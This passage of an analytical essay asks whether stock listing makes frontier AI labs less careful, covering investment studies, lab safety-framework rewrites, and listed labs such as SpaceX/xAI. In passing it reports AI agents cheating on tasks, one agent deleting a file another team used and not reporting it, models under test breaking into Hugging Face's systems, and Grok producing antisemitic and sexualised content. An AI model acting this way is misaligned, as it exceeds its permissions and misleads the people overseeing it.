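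It is much less clear whether listed companies also invest less. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, matched listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using more than 400,000 yearly records from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. The gap in responsiveness disappeared among companies whose share prices barely moved on earnings news, as one would expect if managers were holding back investment to please the market.

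Other evidence points the opposite way. Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, examined 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company that could afford to drill. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used tax returns, which cover private companies better than most sources. They found similar spending on buildings and equipment, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research and development relative to their assets. An earlier version, Feldman and colleagues' *The Long and Short of It* (2018), followed individual companies over time and found that they shifted investment towards research after listing and away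 from it after going private.

Frontier labs resemble the gas drillers more than the average company, since they have more projects than they can fund and each project is enormous. A listing is therefore more likely to speed up their research than to slow it down. That doesn't help people who want a slowdown, because a larger research budget can go almost entirely into making models more capable. Bernstein's result also suggests that a company can maintain its total research output while losing the more speculative work and the people who do it.

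### Investors who own several rivals

A listing could also reduce competition if the same funds end up owning shares in all the labs. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated that US air fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They also used the fund manager BlackRock's purchase of a rival in 2009 to test this, because it increased the overlap between airlines' shareholders more on some routes than on others, for reasons unrelated to air travel.

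The main objection is that their measure of overlap also includes each airline's share of the market, which depends partly on its prices. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reanalyzed the airline data in 2022 and concluded that the link with fares came from the market shares, not ownership. It is also unclear how a fund with a small stake in every airline would get managers to compete less.

The idea would matter a great deal for AI if it were right. In the 2013 model of the race, labs cut corners because each cares which one wins, and an investor with equal stakes in two labs would have no reason to care. But the same funds usually also own shares in chipmakers and cloud companies, which earn more when the labs race. The evidence for the idea is weak, so it would be unwise to count on shareholders to slow the labs down.

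### What carries over to AI labs

The coal-mine study is the most relevant to AI because the extra risk came from unlikely accidents. Suppose a precaution prevents an accident that would otherwise have a 1% chance of happening each year. A manager who drops the precaution and leaves five years later has a 95% chance of leaving before the accident happens, and gets credit for the savings. With thousands of mines, somebody eventually notices the pattern in the death figures. A catastrophe caused by an AI model might have no earlier cases to learn from, so neither investors nor regulators could correct the mistake in time.

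Miners can also protect themselves better than the people a dangerous AI model might hurt. They can join a union or claim compensation, and they know when a tunnel is unsafe. People with no connection to an AI lab have no similar leverage over it, so most of the factors that weakened the effect in Caskey and Ozel's data would be missing. Government contracts are the exception, because a government that buys AI models could refuse to deal with a lab that has a poor safety record.

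But a listing probably changes less at a lab than it did at a mine. The private mine owners who kept their workers safer lived nearby, whereas OpenAI's largest private investors, such as Amazon, expect rapid growth. A lab with backers like these already faces much of the pressure from investors that private ownership spared a local mining company. The buyout study suggests that such investors will pay for safety when accidents cost them money, but that doesn't mean they will pay to protect outsiders.

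Founders who keep voting control can resist pressure from the stock market, as the secure chief executives in Bernstein's study seem to have done. Those executives used their freedom to back riskier research, which may be good for a software company. But a founder with the same freedom at an AI lab could use it to delay a model or to rush one out.

The evidence on disclosure is the most hopeful, but a listing does not automatically bring that kind of disclosure. Anthropic's listing puts more about its risks on the public record, but the company writes the disclosures itself and the test for what to include is what matters to investors. Copying the mining rule would require an agreed list of events to report, such as releasing a model before its safety tests were complete, and outside inspectors to count them. Even then, the rule might achieve less than it did in mining, because the mines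 gave up output worth about 0.9% of revenue, and holding back a major new model for a few months could cost a lab far more.

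## OpenAI and Anthropic rewrite their safety rules, 2025 to early 2026

Frontier labs mostly write their own safety rules, unlike mine owners, who had to follow rules written by Congress. The labs' safety frameworks set out which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks (Anthropic, 2026), but each company still decides most of what its framework requires and can change the text when following it becomes burdensome. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their frameworks so that their duties depend more on what rivals do.

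### Testing times at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. Under the framework, the company would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the score back down, according to a 2024 OpenAI safety update. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first major opportunity to apply these rules. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, according to the Sun Journal. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed source told the Washington Post. OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date and invited staff to the launch party before testing began, according to the Post's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

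OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. A member of its preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, said that dry runs had left enough time to finish, but the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* reported. Even the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected to the order of events, because once a company has announced a launch date internally, acting on a worrying result means overturning the launch rather than just delaying an approval.

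In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that such short tests had become normal. OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one current tester said, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

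OpenAI answered questions about the newspaper's report by pointing to a new version of its framework, dated four days later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper checks. Automation could explain part of the change, since a computer can run in hours what once took people weeks. But it does not explain why the newspaper's eight sources in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) also described less thorough testing with fewer resources. Labs also cannot automate every test. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

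Hurried testing had probably done little harm by then. According to the new framework, OpenAI's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but models that could were coming soon.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated "High" in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is rated "Critical" if it could create a new route to severe harm. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

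The same revision allows an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote. It would first have to do four things:

- confirm that the risks in the world have really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
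- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because employees, customers and regulators could then object. The limit on overall risk is weaker than it sounds. If a rival's model already gives novices good instructions for making a known pathogen, a second model with the same flaw adds little risk, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and honestly report that the overall risk had hardly changed. The last condition does set a minimum level for OpenAI's safeguards, but that level depends on the rival's safeguards.

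Critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, singled out this clause soon after OpenAI published it, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder discussed the new framework alongside the reports of shorter tests. OpenAI itself would decide whether to use the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the result.

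### The "code red" of December 2025

Google launched its Gemini 3 Pro model in late November 2025. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

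OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. It had moved the release up from later in December because of pressure from competitors, according to unnamed sources quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some employees wanted to postpone the release to develop the model further.

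Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the alert would force the company to "focus" and improve its models faster (Fortune, 2025). Simo's statement is compatible with the earlier reports. No lab builds a new model in ten days, so GPT-5.2 must have been nearly finished when Altman sent the memo, but competition could still have changed its launch date.

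The episode is good evidence that a rival's release can change a lab's priorities within days. It reveals little about safety testing, because the employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted to improve the product, and the date moved by a few weeks at most. Competition also held back work on autonomous agents, which may carry more risk than an improved chatbot. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared and that OpenAI expected to end the alert in January.

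### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. A model needed a higher level of safeguards if it crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

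Anthropic tested its models regularly. If it could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. When the new safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers. If these were also impossible, it had to withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to monitor new models in training. If one became as capable as the model it could not secure, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training".

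Anthropic considered the harshest steps unlikely, and its policy was never quite as absolute as the promise sounded. A footnote allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

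Anthropic could also change the standard itself. Version 2.2 of its safety policy, dated 14 May 2025, removed the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that insider theft contributed little to the risks at that level. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, since it first activated ASL-3 safeguards for a model later that month.

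Still, the rule led to safety work. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content about weapons. Anthropic says the policy made such safeguards a requirement for launching a model, when a growing company might otherwise have put other goals first.

### What replaced the promise in version 3

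Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the stricter, industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful labs would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also said its tests were less decisive than it had hoped. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. According to Anthropic, this ambiguous evidence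 had done little to persuade other companies or governments, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

The higher safety levels also posed a practical problem. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided that defining the higher levels loosely enough to always meet them would defeat the purpose of the policy, so it openly changed the commitment instead.

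The new version relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", but it publicly grades its progress toward them. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. In some cases, an outside reviewer must examine the report and publish an opinion.

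Anthropic also kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on what competitors do. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. The table compares the conditions.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | A model needs safeguards that are not ready | A model is highly capable, its safeguards fall short, and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all competitors at that level have strong safeguards |
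| If the facts are unclear | Treat the model as over the threshold | No duty to delay without clear or strong evidence about competitors |
| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the danger and lobby the US government | No duty to delay, but Anthropic must explain its decision |
| Who approves going ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board for changes to the policy | The same two people, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |

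The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that Anthropic consults when it changes the rules.

### One model under both versions

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that crosses the two-years-in-one threshold, which appears in both versions. The company has not finished protecting the model from theft by foreign governments, and a rival has just released a similar model with weak safeguards.

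Under version 2.2, the model would need at least ASL-4 security, designed to stop theft by states, and a written case that Anthropic had controlled the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. By default, Anthropic could not continue training the model or release it without these. The rival's release would let the company use the footnote to lower its requirements, but it would have to change its policy with the board's approval and tell the public how dangerous the situation had become.

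Under version 3.0, Anthropic may continue. It does not have a clear lead, and not every competitor has strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. It must write a report that sets out the risks and benefits, compares its safeguards with its rivals' and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the decision to continue relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version, an outside expert must review a fuller version.

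If the only other lab with such a model had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to delay until its own were at least as good. If no rival were close, Anthropic would have to delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead.

The result would also be different for a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections against this whatever its competitors do. It therefore kept its rule firm for this danger, which it had already learned to manage, but made the rule conditional for dangers it might be unable to manage alone.

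### Whether a rule that depends on rivals can work

A rule like this is weakest when it is most needed, because careless competitors make a race dangerous and a single one is enough to remove the duty to delay. The duty holds only if every lab with a highly capable model also has strong safeguards. Anthropic has to consider OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and several Chinese labs, so that condition will be hard to meet once more than a few of them have such a model.

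Comparing one's own risk with everyone else's also has a flaw when every lab does it. If five labs each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully say that the other four cause most of the danger and that stopping alone would still leave eight of the ten points. If all five continue for that reason, the full ten points remain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a similar distinction between relative and absolute standards, arguing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

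Anthropic replies that stopping alone would give the lead to less careful developers. This is a serious point in the example above, because the rival's model would still be on the market however long Anthropic waited. In the 2013 race model, a little extra caution by the leader can even let a more reckless team win. However, Anthropic is assuming that competitors would not slow down if it did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have followed it before, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. But writing a framework is much easier than halting a training run, so this is only weak evidence that they would follow a pause.

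A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one if it gives rivals a reason to be careful. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards gives them such a reason, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep to a slow pace as long as the others do. The promise works only if labs can see how careful their rivals are, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Rivals must also promise something similar. OpenAI's clause covers only rivals that are less careful than OpenAI, so it allows standards to fall but gives no one a reason to raise them.

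Another argument for making the change before a crisis is that a company that expects to break a promise under pressure does better to say so while others can still prepare. However, Anthropic gave up the commitment when, by its own account, it had not yet had to choose between stopping and falling behind. Anthropic made the change about three months before it announced its draft prospectus, but the timing alone does not show that the planned listing influenced the decision.

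Public goals can still produce results. One of the first Roadmap goals was to build an internal method for finding ways around Claude's biological-weapons safeguards, one that matched the combined findings of outside participants in Anthropic's paid bug-hunting programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But this research project did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so the result is weak evidence of how the company would treat a goal that did.

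### The rules in force in December 2026

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). The company revised version 3 four times between April and July. In April it added a sentence saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or release even where none of its promises about competitors applies. The sentence, repeated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), obliges the company only to consider a pause. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

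Other revisions strengthened outside checks. The trust can now demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July, however, the company stopped sharing the complete reports with every regular employee. At least 200 employees now receive them, and the rest get versions with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

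Anthropic also redefined the "highly capable" threshold, which a model must cross before the company's promises to delay can apply. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or soon will, probably because AI is automating research. The speed test is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress the same. Anthropic could therefore rely heavily on AI to build its next models without triggering these promises.

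Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) under the new system in August. The report argues at length that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, pose a low risk. The evaluation group METR later criticised the report's methods. In November, just before the listing, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). It also aims to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

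The April 2025 framework is the latest version that OpenAI has clearly applied. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It began the rewrite because of Astra's abilities and an incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described expanded monitoring, which had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

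The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

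## Frontier labs that were already listed: Alphabet, SpaceX and two Chinese companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety rules while still private, so pressure from public shareholders cannot have been the direct cause, though the prospect of a listing may have contributed. Alphabet has been publicly traded since 2004, and SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax listed in 2026. If a listing makes a lab less careful, the effect should be easiest to see at companies like these.

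### Alphabet

On 6 February 2023, ten weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, Google announced a rival chatbot called Bard. In a promotional demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reporters noticed the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, which cut the company's market value by about $100bn.

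Investors who sold could have been worried about false answers, about Google losing its search business, or both. Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology on 7 February, and Google's own event the next day offered little in reply. Such a large loss could therefore be read as pressure on Google either to slow down and check its products more carefully or to release them faster.

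Google hurried to release Bard, opening it to the public in the US and Britain six weeks later. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that the manager in charge of AI governance had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. She said that senior leaders had decided on a limited, experimental launch. Google had already declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, so it was rushing before its shares fell. By May 2023, the shares were worth more than before the error.

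Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 March 2025, before its safety documentation was ready. It published a short model card (its name for a system card) 22 days after the release and more detailed results 34 days after the release. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental. Sixty British politicians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its public commitments on safety.

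Private labs did much the same that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that the model was not at the frontier, and xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. Google did better in November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities. Google had the same shareholders throughout, so they can't explain both the delay and the improvement.

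By late 2026 Google had many models to document. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, which tests models for hazards, includes reports on three versions of Gemini 4 dated between 10 and 18 November. The versions behaved quite differently in the tests, so results for one don't reliably predict results for another.

### Control and spending at SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and listed on 12 June. It sold about $75bn of shares, or nearly $86bn including the underwriters' extra allotment, at $135 each, which valued the company at $1.77tn. The research firm Morningstar estimated that it was worth $780bn, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Funds that track certain stock indexes had to buy the shares within ten trading days, whatever the price. Such funds can't avoid a company's shares even if its safety record is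 poor.

Shareholders who object to how SpaceX runs its AI business have few votes. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. The share counts in SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*) imply that all the stock sold in the listing carries about 1% of the votes. SpaceX also plans to use exemptions from some governance rules, which Nasdaq allows when one person controls a company.

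Musk could therefore slow xAI down without outside shareholders' approval, and he has since expressed support for slowing AI development. But his pay gives him a reason to expand. He will fully own about 302 million restricted shares, worth $41bn at the listing price, only if SpaceX meets a series of market-value targets and builds data centres in space that supply 100 terawatts of computing a year. Another billion shares depend on the company's market value and a Mars colony of at least a million people.

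SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $6.4bn in 2025, more than the $4.4bn operating profit from satellite internet, the company's most profitable business. AI accounted for 61% of the company's capital spending that year and 76% in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also has contracts it cannot cancel with cloud providers, which put it under the same pressure as OpenAI, although revenue from its rocket and satellite customers helps cover its costs. It planned to spend part of the money from the listing on more AI computing.

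### Grok before and after the listing

Most of xAI's best-known safety failures happened while it was private. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished the framework in August. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI released Grok 4 the next day without a system card. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it.

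By April, SpaceX was warning in its draft prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into these images, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). In the June version, the company added that it had lost access to markets in the past. It also mentioned an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data and a US inquiry into how chatbots affect children.

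SpaceX also warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". According to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, "Spicy" mode makes sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" mode gives the chatbot a combative personality. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530m for possible losses in lawsuits, some of which might come from complaints about Grok's images.

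But writing about the danger had not led SpaceX to remove either mode by the time it published the June version. Unlike the mine-safety disclosures, a general warning in a prospectus contains no figures that investors can compare between companies. It may even protect the company, because investors who later lose money will find it harder to argue that nobody told them about the risk.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC four days after the listing that SpaceX's prospectus had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger. Losing a lab's founders could affect its products and its safety work.

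A few days before the listing, a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI and SpaceX, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He said he had warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). No court has yet established whether this is true. Kim left in September 2025, before xAI merged with SpaceX, so even if he is right, the case is evidence of how xAI behaved while it was private.

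SpaceX's rocket business has the same owner and shareholders as its AI business, but it needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket. After several test flights of its Starship rocket went wrong, Starship could not fly again until the FAA had decided that the fault posed no danger to the public and had checked any repairs it required. No American regulator had to approve Grok 4 before its release, or decide that Grok was safe after its antisemitic posts. Rocket failures are also easier to see and investigate, but the contrast suggests that a company's safety practice can depend more on what regulators require than on who owns it.

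### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax listed on consecutive days in January 2026, and both needed the money. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu spent more than eight times its revenue on research and development. MiniMax lost $512m on revenue of $53m in the first nine months of that year. Zhipu's prospectus described a crowded market in which the company had only 6.6% of sales, even though it was the largest independent Chinese developer of language models. The legal risks in MiniMax's prospectus included a copyright lawsuit by Disney and two other film studios over its video generator.

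In February, within five weeks of listing, Zhipu released GLM-5 and MiniMax released M2.5, both major models. These launches continued a pace that both companies had set while private. Zhipu had released new versions in July, September and December 2025, and MiniMax had released two between October and December. Investors rewarded the GLM-5 launch by pushing Zhipu's shares up more than a quarter the next day.

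These companies publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, which makes it harder for them to slow down after a release. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models.

Zhipu had a weak safety record before it listed. It signed the same Seoul commitment as xAI and missed the deadline for a framework. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a wider safety index from the Future of Life Institute, covered models from eight developers, including Zhipu's GLM-4.6. Zhipu received a D overall in the index, as did xAI, then still private, and Meta, listed since 2012. Google DeepMind got a C, and OpenAI and Anthropic each got a C+. The index reflects its makers' view of good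 practice, but private companies were near both the top and the bottom.

### Which companies' agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios several times and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

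| Model | Company | Ownership | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Private | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Private when it released the model | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Listed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Private when it released the model | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Listed | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Part of a listed company since June 2026 | 50.9% |
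| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Listed | 62.8% |

The figures for these five models don't establish that being listed makes a company's agents cheat more often. The three models from companies that were already listed, Gemini 4 Neon, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, have an average rate of 41%. That is about 17 times the average for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which is about 2.5%.

The results for Google alone show why that does not follow. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and being listed can't explain any of that 55-point difference because both models came from the same company. The likely causes are differences in training, age and size, since Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. Models from different companies differ in these ways too, and the 38-point gap between the two averages is smaller than the one within Google, so causes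 other than being listed could account for all of it.

A different choice of models reverses the result. Gemini 4 Neon, from a listed company, cheated less than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released while it was private. This comparison is no fairer, because Neon is the newer model.

Adding more models would not help much, because models from one company share staff, data and training methods. Gray Swan tested 20 models from only a handful of companies, far fewer than the number of mine owners in Gilje and Wittry's study. Zhipu, which is listed, and Moonshot, which is private, both release models with downloadable weights, and both companies' models were among the worst performers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

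Small differences in the scores are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, the same as Fable 5.2, but Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for its true rate, and the top of that range is close to Neon's 8.0%. Each of the 25 scenarios counts equally, so always cheating in one adds four percentage points to a model's score. That could account for the difference between Fable and Neon.

The ranking also changes from one test to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. In a British government test of hacking tasks, earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Both companies did much better in Gray Swan's test, which used newer models and different tasks,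 so a low score may not apply to later models or other tasks.

A better test would follow the same company through its listing, as the coal-mine study did. Researchers could give the same tasks to the Claude models that Anthropic released before and after November 2026. But the newer models will also have been trained differently, so they would need to compare several labs that listed at different times. They would also need records of how long each lab tested its models and which releases it delayed, since investors are more likely to affect those decisions than to affect how often a finished model cheats.

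## June and July 2026: filings, new models and a letter from employees

Outsiders rarely see a lab decide whether to delay a model, but several such decisions became public in June and July 2026. In less than six weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI announced draft prospectuses, warned that AI might soon build its own successors, and released stronger models. During the same period, the US government delayed models from both companies.

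| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces its draft prospectus |
| 3 June | OpenAI publishes a blueprint for federal AI law |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* |
| 8 June | OpenAI announces its draft prospectus and publishes a plan by Altman and its chief scientist |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
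| 26 June | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 9 July | OpenAI's date for the public release of GPT-5.6 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into other companies |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |

### What the June papers asked for

The papers dealt with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked anyone to slow down yet, but some journalists treated the papers as calls to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". In The Next Web's summary of Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both labs were "calling for a global slowdown".

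Most of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is evidence from inside the company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic also repeatedly tested how much Claude could speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

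Claude was weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and its newest model suggested a better one 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic concluded from this that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It expected to slow its own development if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as a player in a stag hunt would. A pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic promised research on how labs could check one another, and warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.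 It thought a pause by one lab would achieve much less, because that would change who leads without starting a wider discussion.

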